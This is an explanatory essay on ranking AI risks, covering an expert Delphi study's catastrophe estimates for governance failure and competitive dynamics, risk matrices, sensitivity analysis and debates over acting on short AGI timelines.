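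Saeri and colleagues define governance failure as regulation and oversight that are inadequate and fall behind AI development, leaving governance institutions unable to manage AI risks properly. Of the 24 risks, this is the closest match to governance not being ready for AGI.

The trade news site PPC Land reports a 14% chance of catastrophe from governance failure under business as usual. The site gets the list of top concerns wrong, but this figure is consistent with the paper, which gives a single range of 14–17% for governance failure and competitive dynamics. Governance failure was not among the five most severe risks, so its mean severity was at most 3.44. With mitigations, its chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, because every risk stayed at 5% or more and governance failure was not one of the five that stayed above 10%.

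Experts can disagree widely and still average 14%, as they would if nine said 5% and a tenth said 95%. One member of the panel gave 40%, arguing that governance failure directly causes other harms, such as unsafe releases and races to build autonomous weapons.

That argument makes it unclear which risk a harm should be counted under. If a cyberattack crippled several countries because no regulator had tested the model behind it, experts could blame the attack, the failure of governance or both. The expert who gave 40% counted such knock-on harms. Another expert did the opposite for lack of transparency, giving it a low chance of harm because other risks on the list already covered its consequences. So a low rating for governance failure could mean that an expert thinks governance matters little, or that they counted the damage under other risks.

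The 14% is also not the chance that governance will fail, because two experts could both answer 14% while disagreeing about that chance. One might be certain that governance will fall behind and see a 14% chance that catastrophe follows. The other might give a 28% chance that governance falls behind and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the experts had to assume that governments would stand still, so this was not their prediction. They did not say how likely either scenario was. Events have already departed somewhat from business as usual, for example with the White House Accord.

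Even a clear rating of governance failure would not show whether AGI will arrive before governance is ready. An expert could give governance failure a high rating and still expect governance to be ready first, if they think governments will learn enough from an early catastrophe. Another might expect AGI to arrive in 2032 without adequate rules in place, but give a low rating because the ratings only cover the period up to 2030. The 14% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the chance that AGI comes first.

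### Competitive dynamics

The competitive dynamics risk covers developers and states that rush to build and use AI for economic or strategic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. One expert compared this with the car and chemical industries, where firms have sold products they knew would probably do great harm. The expert expected the pressure to be stronger in AI because the winner may take the whole market.

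A race would probably bring AGI sooner, and it could also affect when governance is ready. Another expert argued that a race weakens governance because the largest developers lobby for deregulation and set their own standards. The same expert noted that a change in the political climate can alter the priorities of bodies such as CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument, based partly on another set of ratings. For almost every risk, the panel gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. A developer that slows down to be careful falls behind its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Developers therefore have a reason to press for weaker rules, and the two groups with the most responsibility could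 both end up doing less to control the risks.

If this is right, early AGI and unready governance tend to occur together, so multiplying separate forecasts of the two would understate the chance that AGI comes first. The ratings can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because they measure only how much harm experts expect from a race.

### How mitigations change the order

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chances of catastrophe fell by very different amounts:

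| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14% | 5–10% |
| False information | 13% | 7% |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information are PPC Land's readings of the results. On these figures, environmental harm and competitive dynamics are tied before mitigations. After mitigations, environmental harm is tied for first place and competitive dynamics is well below it. Mitigations also leave inequality and unemployment, at 11%, ranked above AI that pursues its own goals.

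Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the uneven falls. Some risks may be easier to reduce, work on some may already have begun, and risks that start higher have further to fall. The last reason can't explain the gap between environmental harm and competitive dynamics, which started at the same level.

One expert's comment supports the idea that races are easier to reduce. The expert suggested that developers could found a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards, but was less sure what would work between countries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that one country's rules against dangerous AI may not protect the world if other countries have none.

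The lower ratings may also follow partly from how the scenario is defined. If companies and governments are making sensible efforts to reduce AI risks, they have presumably begun to restrain the race, and governance is already failing less. Experts could then lower both ratings without having a view on which policies work.

Experts also knew that the second scenario was supposed to be safer. One noticed that mitigations had lowered the ratings for overreliance by about five percentage points, and wondered how much of the drop came from a habit of choosing round numbers. Giving each scenario to a different, randomly chosen half of the panel would avoid this problem.

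The mitigations fall well short of governance readiness. Even with them in place, the panel estimated a 12% chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to catastrophe within five years, and few people would say that governments facing that risk were managing AI.

### Whether the experts overrate the risks

The experts may see more danger than other people would, because they study AI risk for a living and volunteered for a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, which were the only ones they rated. The paper also cites the gap between experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

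The 2026 Delphi study defends its use of specialists on the grounds that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and that the panel's judgements are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. The first point is a good reason to ask specialists, but knowing a subject well does not make someone's probabilities accurate. The second is weak support, because even 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but according to the study the comparison is difficult because one tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

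LEAP's forecasts, which allow a closer comparison, imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Some of the difference may come from the Delphi study's broader definition, which includes harm to democracy and privacy as well as losses that build up gradually. LEAP also reports medians, while the Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can raise. Even so, the comparison somewhat supports the suspicion that the Delphi panel's figures are too high.

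If every expert exaggerated by the same proportion, the ranking would not change. But the 34 people who rated environmental harm may have been more alarmed about their subject than the 68 who rated competitive dynamics were about theirs. The data are public, so other researchers could check this by comparing the two risks using only experts who rated both.

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies, and 10% as a convenient reference level with no special meaning. They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, such as those for dams, and that AI therefore needs much stronger controls. This argument works only if the figures are roughly accurate probabilities.

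The paper lists several other limits:

- **Sample:** Among those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America.
- **Scale:** A loss of $50 billion has no level of its own, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The examples at each level may not be equally bad either, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.
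- **Categories:** "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national weapons programmes and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools.
- **AI welfare:** The scale had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.
- **Cost and feasibility:** Experts did not say which measures would work or what they would cost, so a government can't tell from the ranking where its money would prevent the most harm.

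## How far risk rankings depend on the chosen numbers

Many governments, insurers and charities decide which risks to tackle first by multiplying each risk's probability by its severity. AGI arriving before governance is ready could be ranked this way, but its place would depend on the numbers chosen. The ordering formula can give a probability anywhere from 17% to 98%, depending on the dates used, and nobody has measured the severity.

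### Probability times severity

The product of probability and severity is an *expected loss*, the average damage a risk would do if the same situation came up many times. Here is an invented ranking, with severity on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before readiness, if AGI is near | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| Engineered pandemic | 25% | 90 | 22.5 |
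| Attack on power grids | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| AGI before readiness, if AGI is far off | 38% | 40 | 15 |

The 75% and 38% probabilities both assume a median wait of 15 years for readiness, but the first assumes a 5-year wait for AGI and the second a 24-year wait. AGI before readiness ranks first of the three risks at 75% and last at 38%, even though the estimates of its severity and of the other two risks are unchanged. When a change in inputs or method changes which of two risks ranks higher, it is called a rank reversal.

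The severity figure also depends on a forecast. AGI could come first and do no damage, so the 40 has to be an average across possible outcomes, such as a 50% chance of 80 points of damage and a 50% chance of none. Someone who puts the chance of that damage at only 10% would use a severity of 8. The risk would then rank last even if AGI were certain to come first, so better forecasts of either date could not change that person's ranking.

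### Uneven scales and overlapping risks

Multiplying probability by severity works only if damage rated 80 is twice as bad as damage rated 40. Many scales simply number their levels from 1 to 5, as the 2026 Delphi study did. Suppose each level is ten times as harmful as the one below. A risk with a 50% chance of level 2 harm scores 1.0, and a risk with a 20% chance of level 4 harm scores 0.8. If level 1 is one unit of harm, the expected losses are 5 and 200 units, so the risk with the lower score has 40 times the expected loss.

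Overlap between risks is harder to fix. Suppose AGI makes it easier to engineer a virus, and 10 of the 30 points for AGI before readiness come from pandemics that ready governance would have prevented. Those 10 points are also included in the pandemic's 22.5. Counting them only as a pandemic risk lowers AGI before readiness to 20 and puts the pandemic first, while counting them only under AGI lowers the pandemic to 12.5 and puts it last.

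LEAP's panellists disagreed about this in their written reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main non-AI causes as large risks in their own right. One way to avoid the problem is to estimate how much the total expected loss would fall if governance were ready in time. The 10 points then count towards both the case for better governance and the case for preventing pandemics. The scores no longer add up to the total, but a government can still use them to choose where to act.

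### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid exact figures by using a *risk matrix*, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth.

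Each cell covers a wide range, which is part of the problem. If "likely" means anything above 50%, AGI arriving before governance is ready gets the same rating at 51% as at 94%, although that increase moves it from second place to first in the invented ranking. An increase from 49% to 51% changes the rating even though the risk is almost the same.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the ounce would count as negligible damage and the 10 pounds as marginal or even critical. The matrix therefore rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first spills about 52 pounds a week, roughly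 five times as much as the second.

Errors like this are most common when likely risks tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely. Suppose a grid has only two rows and two columns, divided at a probability of 50% and a severity of 50:

| Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | Medium, because it is likely | 3.5 |
| 5% | 70 | Medium, because it is severe | 3.5 |
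| 40% | 35 | Low, because it is neither | 14 |

The largest risk gets the lowest rating. Ranking these risks by coin toss would be more accurate, so Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this mixture of frequent, minor risks and rare, severe ones is quite common. Lists of AI risks often have it, since they include both frequent small frauds and an unlikely loss of control over AI.

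Cox adds that nobody can objectively categorize the severity of an uncertain consequence, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. If AGI arriving before governance is ready has an even chance of doing 80 points of damage or none, a cautious official might rate its severity at 80, while a colleague might use the average of 40. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. They may still be good enough for identifying trivial risks, but they are too coarse to rank the leading ones.

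### Testing a ranking

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. Starting from the 75% case, the invented ranking responds like this:

| Change | Score for AGI before readiness | Leading rival's score | Rank of AGI before readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 22.5 | 1st |
| Median wait for AGI is 1 year | 38 | 22.5 | 1st |
| Median wait for AGI is 24 years | 15 | 22.5 | 3rd |
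| Median wait for readiness is 5 years | 20 | 22.5 | 2nd |
| Median wait for readiness is 40 years | 36 | 22.5 | 1st |
| Severity is 20 | 15 | 22.5 | 3rd |
| Severity is 60 | 45 | 22.5 | 1st |
| Pandemic has a 10% chance | 30 | 18 | 1st |
| Pandemic has a 40% chance | 30 | 36 | 2nd |

Four of the eight changes move the risk of AGI arriving before governance is ready out of first place, and only one of those four involves the date of AGI. Refining the severity estimate would do more to settle the ranking than refining the date.

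Changing one number at a time doesn't show the effect of changing several together. The score for AGI before readiness falls to 24.6 if the median wait for readiness is 8 years instead of 15, and to 24 if severity is 32 instead of 40. It stays first in both tests, but if both changes are right, its score falls to 19.7 and the pandemic overtakes it.

A *break-even value* is the point at which two risks tie. The risk of AGI arriving before governance is ready ties with the pandemic at a probability of 56% (22.5 ÷ 40 = 0.5625) and with the attack on power grids at 45%. If the median wait for readiness is 15 years, the ordering formula gives corresponding median waits for AGI of about 12 and 18 years. A forecaster whose median for AGI is before about 2038 would therefore rank the AGI risk first, and one whose median is after about 2045 would rank it last.

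Disagreement about when AGI will arrive changes which risk ranks first only if the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the break-even date, 2038. Metaculus's median of 2032 and the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates all fall before it, so those forecasters could rank "AGI before readiness" first without agreeing on a year. LEAP's experts, whose unconditional median is about 2057, would rank it last. But the break-even date also depends on the other inputs. With a severity of 30, the risk would rank first only if the median wait for AGI were 5 years or less. With a severity below 22.5, it couldn't rank first at any date.

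A *simulation* varies all the inputs together. The analyst gives each one a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations, ranks the risks each time and counts how often each comes first. Three values for each of three inputs are enough to show the idea:

- **Probability that AGI comes first:** 38%, 75% or 94%
- **Severity if it does:** 20, 40 or 60
- **Probability of the pandemic:** 10%, 25% or 40%.

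These make 27 combinations. If all are equally likely, AGI before readiness has an average score of 27.6, compared with 22.5 for the pandemic, but it ranks first in only 14 combinations (52%). The pandemic ranks first in 10 (37%) and the attack on power grids in 3 (11%).

The 52% depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so it is not the chance that AGI before readiness is the largest of the three risks. It also assumes that the inputs are independent. If fast AI progress makes both early AGI and an engineered pandemic more likely, the two risks' probabilities should be low, middle or high together, which leaves only nine combinations. AGI before readiness ranks first in five of them (56%), but the pandemic's share falls to 22%.

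Varying a model's inputs cannot correct a mistake in the model itself. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that people strongly disagree about whether the length of coding tasks AI can complete will grow at an ever faster rate, and that this assumption can lead to "vastly different predictions" of when AI will automate coding. An analyst can run the model under each assumption, but the results may be too far apart to average sensibly. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically checked the influential forecasting models for errors or tested them with other assumptions. They recommend that institutions with no stake in the results do so.

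### Reversals in real forecasts

In LEAP's forecasts for 2050, how the two risks below compare depends far more on the method than on the probabilities. Experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, the experts gave 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

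Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five but doesn't change either ranking. The smaller event ranks first by probability in both cases, and the catastrophe ranks first by expected deaths. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the catastrophe's expected toll is over 8 million deaths at a 1% chance, under slow progress, and over 40 million at a 5% chance, under rapid progress. If the smaller event killed 10,000 people on average, far more than its minimum of 50, its expected toll would be only 6,200.

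The break-even chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 130,000, far below LEAP's 1%. But forecasts of rare disasters are unusually sensitive to wording. Karger and colleagues found a 750,000-fold gap between two answer formats. If LEAP's 1% were too high by that factor, the ranking by expected deaths would reverse.

The speed of AI progress matters much more when comparing AI with other causes of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each panellist's total estimate of the risk of catastrophe this century. The median share among experts was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress.

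Almost all of this change comes from the forecasts about AI. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause, which leaves roughly 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%. If that is 30% of the total risk, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. Someone who considers only these two scenarios would therefore rank AI above all other causes combined if they gave rapid progress more than a 37.5% chance, because (37.5% × 10%) + (62.5% × 2%) = 5%. This figure is rough because it combines medians and assumes that no catastrophe has two causes. With a 30% share, AI could still be the largest single cause.

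In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the order of AI and nuclear weapons depended on how bad a disaster had to be. Hadshar reports the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.074% | 0.38% |

An analyst could combine the two rows by deciding how many times worse extinction is than a lesser catastrophe. If the answer is *k*, and a lesser catastrophe counts as 1, the scores in percentage points are:

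- **Nuclear weapons:** 3.926 + 0.074*k*
- **AI:** 1.75 + 0.38*k*

AI and nuclear weapons rank equally when *k*, the weight given to extinction relative to a lesser catastrophe, is about 7. If a typical lesser catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, extinction kills ten times as many people and AI ranks first. If it kills a fifth, extinction kills only five times as many and nuclear weapons rank first. People who also count the future generations that would never live would put AI first by a wide margin. Better forecasting can't settle whether to count those generations, because that is a question of values.

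The comparison also depends on the time period. The same superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, two and a half times as likely by 2050, and less than twice as likely by 2100.

The time horizon has an even larger effect on rankings in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which ranks 33 global risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten years. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and trade restrictions, falls from 1st over two years to 19th over ten.

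AI's drop from 8th to 30th may reflect the change in question more than a difference in perceived risk. For 2026, each respondent chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Only 4% (about 50 of 1,302 people) chose AI, but this was enough for eighth place. For the longer periods, the World Economic Forum asked respondents to rate each risk's severity from 1 to 7 and took a simple average. A few very worried people can raise a risk's rank in a vote but have little influence on an average. The rise from 30th to 5th is better evidence of what respondents believe, because both rankings use the same scale.

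None of the three rankings multiplies probability by severity. The Forum suggests two explanations for AI's low rank over the two-year horizon. Respondents may have thought its dangers were distant, or they may have counted them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation, which ranked second. If they did the latter, AI's rank would partly reflect how the Forum divided its list. The survey ended in September 2025, before the acceleration that led several forecasters to move their dates earlier in November 2026.

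### Whether to act on the best available number

Some people think that decision-makers should take the best available forecast and act on it, even though it is uncertain. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, makes an argument of this kind:

1. Without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence will probably arrive very soon, with a median of perhaps early 2028.
2. There is a substantial chance that, if the leading company fails to make its AI safe while AI research is accelerating, only a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months can prevent catastrophe.
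3. Most people doing non-technical work on AI safety have plans that are unlikely to pay off that quickly.
4. They should therefore probably switch to plans that might.

Jurkovic recommends either persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments or lobbying California for a law or executive order. Lobbying the federal government would become promising if a much more serious AI incident occurred in the next six months.

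The conclusion also assumes that effort does more good when directed at cases in which AI arrives early. Suppose a campaign for an immediate pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if superintelligence arrives before 2029, and do nothing otherwise. Suppose also that building up regulators would lower the risk by 2 points if superintelligence arrives later, and do nothing if it arrives early. The campaign is the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. If the campaign would lower the risk by only 1 point, that threshold rises to 67%.

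*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes forecasts on both sides of the 40% threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a better than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about 20%. With these invented benefits, Kokotajlo should support the campaign and Erdil should support the regulators.

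Sarma and colleagues argue for relying less on any one forecast. Their case also has four steps:

1. Forecasts of particular years are unreliable, and experts may still disagree when governments have to decide.
2. Governments can prepare without agreeing on a probability. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, even if they think it unlikely.
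3. Some measures are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.
4. Governments should put those measures first, and say openly when a policy makes sense only for certain dates.

A supporter of Jurkovic's approach could reply that relying on measures that take years to mature is also a bet that AGI will arrive later. Sarma and colleagues largely concede this, saying that many of their proposed preparations may not be ready in time if the AI company leaders who expect human-level AI by 2029 are right. They recommend starting at once and favouring whatever governments can do quickly. Their second step also relies on probability more than it seems to, because a planner has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to justify funding.

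Sarma and colleagues' approach can also be defended against Jurkovic's argument, because the best available number can change faster than a plan can. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, an earlier post by Jurkovic, assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029, because events in 2025 had fallen slightly short of expectations. In November it went back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

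How much this instability matters depends on the decision. With a 15-year median wait for readiness, Jurkovic's February date gives a 79% chance that AGI comes first, and the November date gives 93%. Both are far above the 56% break-even, so AGI before readiness would have stayed at the top of the invented ranking with either date. The choice of a plan that has to succeed within 6 to 12 months is much more sensitive to the date, because the February date would have left time for slower work.

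The two approaches also differ in how they treat the consequences of being wrong. Preparing too late for AGI could leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards, while preparing too early may just mean paying for testing centres and skilled staff sooner than necessary. But Sarma and colleagues warn that hasty regulation can favour large companies over small ones, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They add that arguing from unequal consequences can, if taken to extremes, justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

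Some people concerned about AI risk think that too much effort already depends on AGI arriving early. Tsvi argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people trying to reduce existential risk overemphasise plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Valentine (2025) suggests in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that they should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a chosen level.

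Deciding in advance when to reconsider keeps people from explaining away each missed date, but only if they can tell when that point has arrived. Valentine admits to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete signs that longer forecasts need revising, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would not tie automatic responses to these signs, because it is hard to know beforehand what a milestone will mean. They also note that AI has passed many remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy. That could equally be a reason to agree on some responses beforehand, since officials who have promised only to reassess may do nothing more.

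### Choices that do not depend on the number

Some measures make sense whether the estimate is 38% or 93%. Sarma and colleagues' list includes technical expertise inside government, the ability to test advanced models, systems for tracking AI's abilities, and forums where countries can coordinate. They also argue that officials need access to models before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists.

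Jurkovic expects AGI far sooner than most experts do, but recommends some of the same work as Sarma and colleagues. Both favour measuring how much AI research the leading companies have automated. Jurkovic sees such measurements as laying the technical foundations for a pause, while Sarma and colleagues consider them the most relevant early warning of rapid gains in capability. A government could fund this work without deciding who is right about when AGI will arrive.

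Kokotajlo and Erdil give different probabilities, but Patel reports that both think the situation is extreme enough at either 20% or 50% to require a sensible plan. Patel also reports that both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. They disagree about a pause, which Erdil considers premature.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also reached similar decisions from very different forecasts. AI experts gave a far higher chance of extinction from AI than superforecasters did. But when Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared how the two groups would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. In the final survey, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the most when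 dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They probably favored AI for the extra resources because they thought it was underfunded compared with other risks. Ranking risks by where to spend the next dollar can therefore give a different order from ranking them by size.

In economic policy, governments can wait for job losses before spending on retraining, but Sarma and colleagues point out that creating the programmes and passing the laws takes years, so this work has to begin before the losses appear.

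Whether to pause immediately depends only partly on when AGI will arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China. Even if the two agreed on the probability that AGI will arrive before governance is ready, they would still disagree about how long the safety work will take and whether China would accept a deal.
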